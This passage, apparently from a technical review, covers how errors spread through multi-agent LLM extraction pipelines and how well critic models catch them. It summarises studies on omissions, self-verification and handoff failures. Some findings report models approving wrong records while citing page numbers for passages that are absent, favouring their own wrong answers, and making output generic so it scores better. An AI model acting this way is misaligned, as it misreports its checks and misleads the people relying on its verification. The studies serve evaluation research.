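1. Run a workflow twice on the same question, once as it stands and once with an error inserted into text that the agents read.
2. Have another language model rate, from 0 to 1, how far each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate ratings for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task.
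3. Use many such pairs to estimate how changes reach each agent's input, and how the agent turns a changed input into a changed output.
4. Combine these estimates along every route from the inserted error to the final answer, and add up the routes.

If there were only one rating, each agent would have a single factor. Three agents in a row that each halve a change would pass on an eighth of it, while three with a factor of 1.2 would enlarge it by 73%. With four ratings, the factors become matrices, because a factual error in one agent's input may show up as irrelevance in its output. For each agent, REPA estimates

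x_in = A f and x_out = M x_in,

where f lists the inserted error and the changes in earlier agents' outputs, A describes how they reach the agent's input, and M describes how the agent responds. An error z that passes through two agents in a row arrives as M₂A₂M₁A₁z. This resembles pⁿ, but it tracks the size of a change and not the chance of success, and the factors can exceed 1. The entries of A and M can't be negative, so in this model two routes can never cancel each other out.

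Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six workflows, including a sequential chain, a vote among parallel agents and a debate. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They inserted factual errors through small, fluent edits, such as changing a name, date or quantity.

When the error was in the input that the agents shared, average accuracy across the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without inserted errors but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. The drop also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh of interconnected agents, but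 only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a feedback loop.

A likely reason for the gap is that agents with the clean text can contradict or outvote a single agent that gets a false date. When they all read the same false date, they tend to agree on it, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Part of the gap may also arise because a shared error enters the workflow at several points instead of one.

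### When the source itself is wrong

Suppose text-recognition software turns the 42% in the rat paper into 12%, and the extractor records 12%. The critic compares the record with the same faulty text, finds a match and accepts it. A second critic with that text would probably accept it too, and the record would pass a quotation check. Catching the error requires different evidence, such as an image of the page, the same figure elsewhere in the paper or a later correction. A misprint in the paper itself is harder to catch, because the page image contains it too.

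Builders can also miss such errors when they measure quality. If they take the reference answers from the same faulty text and score outputs for faithfulness to it, 12% counts as correct.

The small loss from errors at a single agent probably depends on the other agents having the clean text. In many extraction pipelines, they don't have it. The critic may see only the quotation that the extractor supplied, and the curator may see only the records. Everything the later agents read then contains the extractor's mistake, so such a pipeline may behave more like the shared-error condition even though only one agent made an error.

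This inference applies question-answering results to extraction, which is a different task. A model's training data may include facts about a Wikipedia topic that help it reject a false edit, but the data is unlikely to include how much of a new compound reaches a rat's bloodstream. In the question-answering work, a language model also graded the final answers for correctness, and all the agents ran on Qwen models.

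REPA was better at ranking the conditions by how strongly an error would reach the final answer than at predicting the size of the effect. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a formula that skipped the intermediate agents. Its predictions of size were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for that formula. The rating model for this test was also told about the inserted error and instructed not to treat that information as evidence, so its ratings may be tidier than those of an uninformed rater. The accuracy losses don't depend on these ratings.

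### Finding where an error began

The agent with the visibly worst output may only be passing on a fault from upstream. To work back to the source, REPA measures how much each agent's output has deteriorated, subtracts the part that upstream deterioration would explain, and selects the agent with the most unexplained deterioration.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on new questions after disabling the first agent in the workflow. It identified the faulty agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. The false positive rate fell from 23% to 5%.

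In another test, they disabled one or two agents and had each method choose one agent whose original prompt would be restored. REPA's choices raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of the intact workflows. They also used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over using no retrieval and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process). Giving the evidence to every agent used far more tokens. Accuracy was then 2 points higher than with REPA's single agent on the 9-billion-parameter model and more than 2 points higher on the 14-billion-parameter one, but 4 points lower on the largest.

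These faults were much easier to find than a misread number. A disabled agent returned only a notice that no answer was available, and the rater checked only whether each output had any substance. If the extractor had written 24% instead of 42%, the rater would have recorded no fault. The 77% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well plausible wrong values can be traced through a dataset.

### When later agents rewrite the work

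In some systems, later agents revise earlier output instead of giving a verdict on it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found that errors shrank in such chains (*Hallucination Cascade*, 2026). They ran 500 chains of two or three agents that answered questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, but no source documents, and wrote a new version.

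An automated scorer split each answer into individual claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But factual accuracy, a separate score, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

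The falling hallucination score is compatible with Yu and colleagues' findings. An error in these chains began with one model, not with a falsehood planted in material that all the agents had to rely on, and the next agent was a different model that might correct it. This is closer to the condition in which only one agent received the error, where the damage was small.

The two scores can fall together because revision removes true content as well as false. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked what happened to individual claims from one agent to the next:

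| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Hallucination preserved | 21.3% |
| Hallucination weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Hallucination amplified | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected (a true claim distorted or needlessly removed) | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 1.6% |

An agent that replaces "photosynthesis produces glucose" with "plants make nutrients" is less likely to be wrong, but its claim is also less likely to match a reference fact. Similarly, replacing "42% in fasted rats" with "moderate absorption in rats" would make a dataset entry safer but nearly useless.

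The size of the improvement is open to doubt because the hallucination score depends partly on how similar each claim is to the closest item in a list of reference facts. It isn't the share of claims that are false. If it were, an answer with 79% accuracy could score at most about 0.21, not 0.42. Such measures can treat "42%" and "24%" as nearly the same, and they can penalise a true claim that is missing from the list. Answers may therefore score better just by becoming more generic.

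A bigger problem is that GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always wrote third. Each model's average score equals the average for agents in that position to six decimal places. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 therefore combines the effect of revision with the effect of changing models.

A separate comparison of model orders helps separate the effect of revision from that of the final model. Chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and about 0.33 when it wrote last, which suggests that revision accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.15 improvement. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 also had a factual accuracy of 0.789 and 0.791, about the same as first agents in the main experiment. The loss of accuracy may therefore come more from the choice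 of final model than from revision. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for this comparison, so the split is only approximate.

The hallucination score rose from 0.272 to 0.346 when the researchers removed refinement by later agents. It rose almost as much, to 0.338, when they kept the refinement but stopped splitting answers into claims, which is a step in the scoring rather than in the agent chain.

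The three-agent chain was less factually accurate than every simpler method in the main comparison. It scored 0.769, compared with 0.792 for a single agent, 0.801 for a single agent told to reason step by step and 0.815 for one with retrieved documents. The study is reasonable evidence that later agents remove some unsupported claims, but not that a longer chain of rewriting would make a dataset's records more accurate.

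### What gets lost at the handoff

Uncertainty expressed by one agent can be lost when its work passes to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compares five ways of organising agents that all ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents forecast the answers to 100 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, without web search. One design was a sequential pipeline in which a researcher agent passed notes to an analyst agent, which passed an analysis to a forecaster agent.

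One question was whether the Buffalo Bills would beat a 7.5-point spread in an American football game. The market put the chance at about 50%, and the other four designs answered 50%. The pipeline answered 25%, and the Bills beat the spread. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that the forecaster would commit to a number once the first two stages had produced any analysis, even though the analysis contained no real evidence.

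This is a plausible account of one case, but events with a 25% chance do happen, and the researchers discuss this market because the designs disagreed on it so much. Overall, the pipeline had the best Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) at 0.153, compared with 0.159 for averaging independent agents and 0.181 for agents that had to reach a consensus. However, no difference between two designs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a question about the oil price, the pipeline gave the outcome that occurred an 85% chance, while the debating agents gave it 12%. Both passing work down a line and letting agents discuss it can therefore create false confidence.

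An extraction schema that requires an entry in every field can hide uncertainty, because the extractor may guess when the source doesn't state a value, and later agents receive that guess as fact. A "not stated" option would let the critic and curator see the uncertainty.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists four kinds of handoff failure from earlier research: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. In the rat example, they might look like this:

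- **Data gap:** the record reaches the curator without the feeding state.
- **Referential drift:** "compound 3" means one substance to the extractor and another to the critic.
- **Signal corruption:** 42% becomes 24% on the way.
- **Capability gap:** the critic has to check a value in a graph but can't read images.

A data gap can arise even when each agent works sensibly, because an agent often has to summarise before anyone knows which details will matter. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, using single agents that searched system logs for the causes of computer outages. The agents failed to retrieve the evidence they needed more often than they retrieved it and ignored it. When the researchers reordered the investigation to run from symptoms to cause, without adding information, consistency across repeated runs improved by 14% to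 70%, depending on the model. An extractor that drops the feeding state faces a similar problem, because that detail matters only once the curator compares records.

### What failed runs have in common

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures more broadly. Its taxonomy, MAST, draws on 1,642 records of multi-agent runs, mostly with models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: system design problems, such as agents disregarding their instructions; breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and missing or faulty verification.

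Many of the systems had a verifier, but its checks were often superficial. A software verifier, for example, can confirm that a program compiles without testing whether it does its job. Similarly, a critic in an extraction pipeline could confirm that a record has a number, a unit and a quotation without checking that the number belongs to the right group of rats. In one case study, adding a check against the task's overall goal raised the success rate by 15.6%.

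*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems behind MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history or repeating a step, depend on that shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. An extraction pipeline that gives each agent a fresh context should therefore have fewer of these failures, but it has more handoffs where information can be lost.

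Successful runs also contain errors, so a list of failures doesn't show which ones decide the outcome. Jha and colleagues applied MAST to their outage investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification best distinguished the two groups. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones.

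## What a critic catches and what it misses

Critics find some kinds of error far more easily than others, and the largest difference is between content that shouldn't be in the output and content that is missing from it.

### Added content and omissions

The best measurements of this difference come from medicine. AI scribes turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well such critics find errors. They repaired a set of notes so that each covered the important facts in its transcript, then made copies with one error each. In 298 of the 500 resulting pairs, the copy lacks a fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. In the other 202, a fact has been added or altered.

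Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the probability that a critic scores the flawed copy below the complete original, with ties counting as half. A critic that guesses scores 0.5. Fox and colleagues built eight critics by combining three choices:

- whether to check only that the transcript supports the note, or also that nothing important is missing
- whether to answer yes or no, or to give a score from 0 to 10
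- whether to ask once, or to ask eight times and combine the answers

On added or altered content, the eight critics scored between 0.79 and 0.94. On omissions they scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

In practice, a critic gets one note and has no complete original to compare it with. The table gives results for three of the eight critics. The flagging rates are based on 293 notes with an omission and 112 complete notes.

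| Critic | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and gaps, yes/no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and gaps, 0–10 score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The yes-or-no critic that looks for gaps flags four in ten notes with an omission, but also nearly a third of complete notes. The scoring critic is the best of the eight at telling which note in a pair has an omission. When it judges single notes, however, it flags flawed ones only slightly more often than complete ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

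Added and altered content is also harder to catch without an original for comparison. Fox and colleagues ran the scoring critic on 300 medical texts without source documents, so it had to rely on medical knowledge. Physicians had labelled an error in 156 of the texts, and none of these errors were omissions. The critic caught 51% of them at a false rejection rate of 10%, and it might do better with a source.

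All eight critics ran on one GPT-family model with no reasoning step and a tight limit on answer length. Two also ran on a Gemini model and showed the same gap, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of the Gemini critics flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of complete notes. The gap appears in both model families, but the catch rate depends on the model.

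People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

Errors in an extraction pipeline include additions, such as an invented figure for dogs, and omissions, such as a missing figure for fed rats. Omissions are often more common, as they were in Oami and colleagues' tests on sepsis studies. An ordinary critic is weakest at catching omissions, which may be the extractor's most common error.

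### Why stricter instructions don't help

Fox and colleagues propose that an omission gives the critic nothing to check. If a note says that a patient takes aspirin, the critic can search the transcript for a passage that supports or contradicts this, but if the note leaves the aspirin out, there is no statement to look up.

In a test called AbsenceBench, models compared an original document with an edited one. They were good at spotting inserted text and much worse at spotting deleted text. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate pieces of text to one another, and a deletion leaves no text to relate. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the lost performance. A critic in a pipeline can't use this remedy, because inserting the placeholders requires already knowing what is missing.

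If this explanation is right, asking the same question differently should help little. Fox and colleagues tested five kinds of change. Three of these are the choices that define the eight critics. Together, those three raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.50 to 0.63, but they did not make the critic useful on single notes.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. One critic already in commercial use had a line in its prompt saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes that the critic flagged to 25.6%, compared with 13.1% when the line was only deleted. The critic flagged 12.1% of complete notes with both of these prompts, so the improvement was real but small.

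Finally, an automated optimiser rewrote prompts, tested each new version and kept it if it scored better. Some rewrites seemed to help on the data the optimiser used to choose them, but none of the gains carried over to 47 consultations it had not used.

Most of these changes made the critic stricter without making it more accurate. When Fox and colleagues told a critic to check the physician-labelled texts for completeness as well as correctness, it caught 97% of the errors instead of 88%, but it also flagged 73% of the correct texts instead of 53%. At the same false rejection rate of 10%, both prompts caught the same share of errors, so the higher catch rate alone was not evidence that the new prompt was better.

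Letting the model reason before answering raised a plain critic's paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.67 on a held-out set of 131 omissions. Performance on added and altered content also rose, so the gap between those errors and omissions did not close.

### Checking facts one at a time

Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the open question of whether anything is missing with many small questions about particular facts. Their pipeline has four steps:

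1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another call removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A critic looks for each remaining fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Another method lists and checks in a single call. The prompt optimiser had already produced a prompt with these instructions, but the model could not follow them properly during the search because it had no room to reason. The same prompt worked much better when the model had that room.

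| | Four-step pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Flags notes with any omission | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Flags notes with a critical omission | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Flags complete notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired score, added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

Both methods are clearly better than the eight original critics, but even the single call accepts 63% of notes that have an omission. It catches more of these notes than the pipeline does, at a tenth of the cost, but it doesn't identify the missing fact, so someone has to reread the whole note.

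The list of facts accounts for only about a third of the pipeline's advantage. On the held-out omissions, giving a plain critic the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. The questions also have to be about facts, since a critic that scored the note on several general criteria reached only 0.57 on the full set of omissions.

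How the pipeline combines its verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. Each note had about 38 facts, so one missing fact hardly changed the note's average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The pipeline caught 7.6% of the held-out omissions when it used a cut-off on this average. It caught 20.6% from the same verdicts, at the same false rejection rate, when it flagged every note with an absent critical fact.

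The benchmark may favour this method, because the team also listed facts from transcripts to build the benchmark, partly with the same models. This overlap is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because a much simpler fact-by-fact critic, with different prompts and a different model for the listing, reached 0.80 on the held-out omissions.

The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes in which a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere, and the single call flagged four. The equivalent in a dataset would be a record whose feeding-state field is empty but whose supporting quotation mentions that the rats had fasted. A critic that checks whether the fact appears anywhere in the record will approve it, but anyone who filters the dataset by feeding state will miss the record.

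The pipeline is also poor at catching invented facts, because adding one doesn't leave any real fact missing. Builders who use it need another critic to check that the source supports the record.

The thresholds did not carry over to real notes either. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those an earlier review had cleared. The single call flagged 85% and 44% of the same groups. Real notes leave out many more facts than the benchmark's complete notes do, and some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions the earlier review missed. After Fox and colleagues reset the single call's threshold on the real notes, it flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of the cleared ones.

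For a scientific paper, this method means running a second extractor that can't see the first one's records, then comparing the two lists. The comparison can reveal an omission only if the second extractor lists the missing fact. When Vivekanantha and colleagues ran two models on the same knee-surgery studies, the models mostly fell short in the same fields, so some omissions would go undetected. Fox and colleagues' extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for a set of invented consultations, but listing facts may be harder for papers, which, unlike consultations, can have tables, footnotes and supplementary files.

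### Right values in the wrong place

A record can be wrong even when all its values are genuine, because one of them may belong to another paper or another field. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a critic would notice such errors. They used data that a person had already extracted for their review of policies on health in urban planning. In autumn 2024, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the extracted table for ten documents, and gave it the documents and the review's protocol.

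The model described the original table as accurate and suggested some changes. It proposed 38 extra excerpts for the main findings. The reviewer thought eight of them might be useful. Most of the others were already in the table, and four came from the wrong document or from the table itself.

The team then put deliberate errors into the table and repeated the check, with a prompt that stressed careful comparison with the documents.

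| Seeded error | Errors the model passed |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 9 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 7 of 7 |
| Entries swapped between columns or between documents | All 40 affected cells |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 3 of 4 |

By the team's count, the model caught 2 of 39 errors. When it said the swapped entries were correct, it cited page numbers for them. For two of the inserted sentences, it cited pages where they did not appear. A critic's page reference is therefore not evidence that the critic found the passage, but a person or a program can use it to check.

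A wrong date is altered content, and Fox and colleagues' critics could usually tell altered content from the correct version. The amount of work in each call may explain why the results differ. Each of Fox and colleagues' critics compared one note with one transcript, while Stewart-Evans and colleagues gave the model five documents at a time and asked it to check every field in one prompt. With that much to check, the model may have compared very little of the table with the documents. Neither study varied the workload, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

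This is a small test of one old model, so the 5% catch rate is weak evidence about current models that check one record at a time. But the method takes little effort, and any builder can repeat it. The model's approval of the original table looked reasonable because the table was accurate. Only the seeded errors showed that the model would approve an inaccurate table too.

### Alarms and approvals

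A critic's alarms and its approvals can differ greatly in reliability. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured both for terminal agents, which complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, three times each on the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark. For each session, they recreated the computer's state at the agent's first complete attempt, ran the official test on it and compared the result with the agent's own checks of that attempt.

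| Measure | Average over ten models |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong attempts that raised an alarm | 61.4% |
| Share of correct attempts that got an approval | 90.3% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 92.7% |
| Share of approvals that were right | 51.5% |

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. An alarm was strong evidence that an attempt was wrong, but an approved attempt was about as likely to be wrong as right.

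The reliability of a critic's alarms and approvals depends heavily on the share of attempts that were correct to begin with, which was only 31.9% here. Suppose a critic had the same success rates on wrong and correct items, but 900 of the 1,000 records it checked were correct. It would reject 61 of the 100 wrong records and about 88 of the correct ones, so only 41% of its alarms would be right. It would approve about 812 correct records and 39 wrong ones, so 95% of its approvals would be right. These two percentages are nearly the reverse of those for the original attempts.

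With a good extractor, most of the records the critic rejects may be correct, and a builder who discards them all loses nearly a tenth of the good data. It may be better to have a person review them. Of the records the critic approves, 95% are correct, compared with 90% of all records before its review.

Luo and colleagues counted an alarm whenever a check's output contradicted a task requirement, even if the agent did not notice at first. They counted an approval whenever at least one check succeeded and none exposed an error, so a check as narrow as confirming that a file existed could be enough.

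Three language models applied these definitions to the sessions. On 20 sessions with human-corrected labels, they were right 77% to 87% of the time, so the rates are somewhat uncertain.

The four models with the highest final scores caught a smaller share of their own wrong attempts (49% to 58%) than the six weaker models, all from the Qwen family (63% to 72%). This is probably because strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to find. When a builder switches to a better extractor, the critic's old catch rate may no longer apply, so the rate is worth measuring again.

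These agents could run programs, and a failure to compile is clear evidence of an error. An extraction critic that only reads text lacks such evidence, so it may do worse. The agents were also checking their own work, which a model may judge more leniently.

### From an alarm to a correct record

Catching an error improves recall only if something then corrects it. The terminal agents repaired 49.4% of the errors that their checks exposed, ranging from 24% to 76% across the ten models. In some of the failures, the agent may have overlooked the evidence, since an alarm could occur without the agent noticing it. Even so, the agents' work after their first attempt raised the average success rate from 31.9% to 57.3%.

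Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check and repair first attempts by three smaller models, then trained the smaller models on those repairs. Their success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points when they were trained on the stronger model's complete solutions.

A critic can also correct extracted values. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) describes a system at the software company Box that extracts fields such as the parties, dates and governing law from contracts. A grader model receives the contract, the list of fields and the extracted values. It scores each value from 0 to 1 and supplies a new value where it finds an error.

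On a public set of contracts that legal experts had labelled, 73.3% of the extractor's values matched the experts' answers before grading and 80.5% matched after. On hard cases, the share rose from 61.1% to 76.6%.

The grader's values differed from the extractor's in 13.7% of cases, which puts limits on how many errors it fixed. If each value counts as either right or wrong, the grader corrected between 27% and 39% of the wrong values and spoiled at most about 4% of the right ones. Most of the wrong values stayed wrong, but the grader corrected far more values than it spoiled.

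It is less clear why grading helped. Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one. But the grader also read the contract again, so some of the gain could come from a second attempt. They don't name the grader's model, which may have been stronger than the extractor's. Comparing the grader's results with values the same model extracts without seeing the proposed ones would help separate these explanations.

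Omissions are also easier to detect in the contract task because its list of fields is fixed and a missing date leaves a blank. The system can then retry with the values it has already found included in the prompt. One such retry raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.81 with one model and from 0.82 to 0.84 with another. Missing records are harder to detect in a paper that may contain any number of measurements, because there is no fixed list to check against.

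When a critic finds an error, a pipeline can either redo the work from before the mistake or try to fix the result. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *AndroidFlux* for agents that operate Android phones. They restored the phone to a point near an agent's first error and let other agents continue. Starting just before the error rather than just after it raised the success rate by 8.8 points when the error came within the first three steps, and by 3.4 points when it came after seven or more steps.

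Another test left the error in place and supplied one recovery action, taken from either a successful or a failed recovery. Actions from successful recoveries made no useful difference after early errors but added 5.9 points after late ones. Extracting a record usually takes few steps, so by analogy extracting a rejected record again may work better than patching it, but this still needs testing on documents.

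### What a critic adds to precision

Removing the critic and running the rest of the system unchanged is the most direct way to find out what it contributes. Rashno and Zulkernine (2026), in *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation*, did this with a system that labels the emotions of people in short video clips. Separate agents describe the images, the voice and the words, another combines their observations into a set of labels, and a critic can request one revision. In this test, all the agents run on the same 38-billion-parameter model.

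| | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the critic | 64.5% | 58.3% | 61.2% |
| Without the critic | 61.5% | 59.9% | 60.7% |

The critic raised precision by 3.0 points and lowered recall by 1.6, so the F-score hardly changed. Rashno and Zulkernine removed six components one at a time, and removing the critic changed the F-score the least. The test used only 480 clips, so a difference of half a point could easily be chance. The higher precision and lower recall are what one would expect from a critic that removes some wrong labels along with a few right ones.

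A few extra points of precision may justify losing some correct records if a single wrong value could spoil an analysis. But if the extractor already misses a large share of the values, a critic that removes more correct ones makes the main problem worse.

Lim and colleagues used Gemini Flash 3.0 to find the first error in each recorded phone session. The model first proposed steps where the agent might have gone wrong, then checked each proposal against the screen that followed. They tuned both stages to avoid false labels, even though this meant missing some errors, because every later experiment would start from the labelled step. Precision against human labels was 90.8% for the two stages together, so the figure doesn't show how much the check contributed.

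### Judgements without an answer key

Builders ask critics some questions that the source doesn't answer. A paper reports how many rats were used, but a critic rating the quality of the experiment has to make its own judgement. The closest evidence on how well models make such judgements comes from tests in which they assess research proposals.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with labels derived from peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The ICLR reviewers had seen the results of the research, so experts also judged 327 of the proposals without the results. On average, the models approved 91% of the proposals that the experts labelled sound, but also 65% of those labelled weak. They approved almost the same share of weak proposals when the conference labels were used.

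A harsher prompt made the models reject about 85% of the weak proposals, but their average F1 over the two classes rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%. Such a small rise, with so many more weak proposals rejected, means the models must also have rejected many sound ones. As with the medical critics, the prompt mainly changed how strict the models were.

Comparing two proposals avoids the problem of strictness, because the model has to prefer one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this format for AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the labels they were strongly confident in. On the resulting 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among people.

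With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%, so the 60% score is weak evidence of skill. The evidence for a gap between the model and the researchers is stronger.

A critic has to make this kind of judgement to check a field such as "study quality". A builder can often replace that field with facts that the paper reports, such as whether the researchers assigned the rats to groups at random and how many rats dropped out. The critic can check those facts against the text, and the dataset's users can decide how much weight to give the study.

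## When a model checks its own work

The simplest way to add a critic is to call the extractor's model again with a new prompt. Whether this makes the dataset more accurate depends on how the model judges its own mistakes, which may differ from how it judges mistakes in general.

### The errors that survive a check

A wrong record reaches the dataset only if the extractor makes a mistake and the critic then accepts it:

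P(error survives) = P(extractor errs) × P(critic accepts, given that error)

The last factor is the critic's false acceptance rate on this extractor's errors, which may be quite different from its rate on a benchmark or on another model's errors.

Suppose an extractor makes 100 mistakes and two checks follow, each of which misses 10% of mistakes when tested alone. If their misses are unrelated, ten mistakes get past the first check and one of those gets past the second. But the ten that get past the first check are probably harder to spot than the rest, for instance because a table heading is ambiguous. If the second check misses 60% of them, six mistakes survive instead of one. The second check can still have an overall miss rate of 10%, because it may miss only four of the other 90.

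Error correlation accounts for the difference. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, the chance that both miss the same error is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their misses. That is 1% when r is 0, 6% when r is about 0.56, and 10% when r is 1, in which case the second check catches nothing the first missed. The two miss rates don't determine r, so multiplying them can badly overstate the protection.

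A critic that runs on the same model as the extractor is a second check by that model. The only extraction mistakes left for it to catch are those the model failed to avoid the first time.

### Early research on self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early result. According to the summary in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), models that reviewed and revised their own answers without outside information often failed to improve them and sometimes made them worse. Later work found that models had trouble finding errors but could repair a mistake if someone told them where it was. When self-correction did work, the model usually had outside feedback, such as the result of running a program.

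Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, so the 2023 result reflects a limit of older models, not a permanent one. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a second pass raised Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy from 74.0% to 78.3% on Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from correlations.

Part of the older failure came from how the prompt presented the error. Chat models receive text labeled as the model's own reasoning, a user's message or tool output. Chen and colleagues planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check it. They then repeated the claim under a different label, such as a user's message or an entry in the system's memory.

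The experiment included 30 trials for each of 12 pairings of a model with a task. In ten of the pairings, the best label significantly raised the share of trials in which the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 40% to 90% on arithmetic, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 53% to 93%. The final answers did not improve in the same way, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the false claim. The difference matters for a pipeline because a critic has to report errors.

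A separate critic call already presents the record as outside text, which should avoid most of this problem. It may not help with mistakes that the model is prone to repeat. A model that can multiply 5 by 16 can reject 96 as the answer, but it may misread the same table heading a second time, however the record is presented.

The prompt can also undo the benefit. With an ordinary prompt, the models adopted a false claim from an outside source in no more than 3.3% of cases. A single added line telling them to rely on the claim and skip any checking was enough to remove this resistance. So a critic's prompt shouldn't describe the extractor's records as reliable.

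### A model's own wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models had made by themselves. It tested six small open models that read both images and text, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets, such as where in the body a finding was. The same model then received the image, the question and its answer in a fresh context, and judged whether the answer was correct.

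On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Balanced accuracy averaged about 55%, compared with the 50% a model would score by accepting every answer.

To test whether these models were simply lenient towards all answers, Jin and colleagues had all six judge every wrong answer that any of them had given, without telling them which model it came from. The analysis of the 122,364 verdicts adjusted for some models being more lenient and for some models' mistakes being easier to accept. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was the judging model's own.

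Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An acceptance rate of 50% corresponds to odds of 1. Odds of 2.32 correspond to a rate of 2.32 / 3.32, or 70%, and odds of 8.53 to a rate of 90%. The next table applies the same calculation to other starting rates.

| Accepts other models' wrong answers | Accepts its own, at 2.32 times the odds | Accepts its own, at 8.53 times the odds |
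|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 68% |
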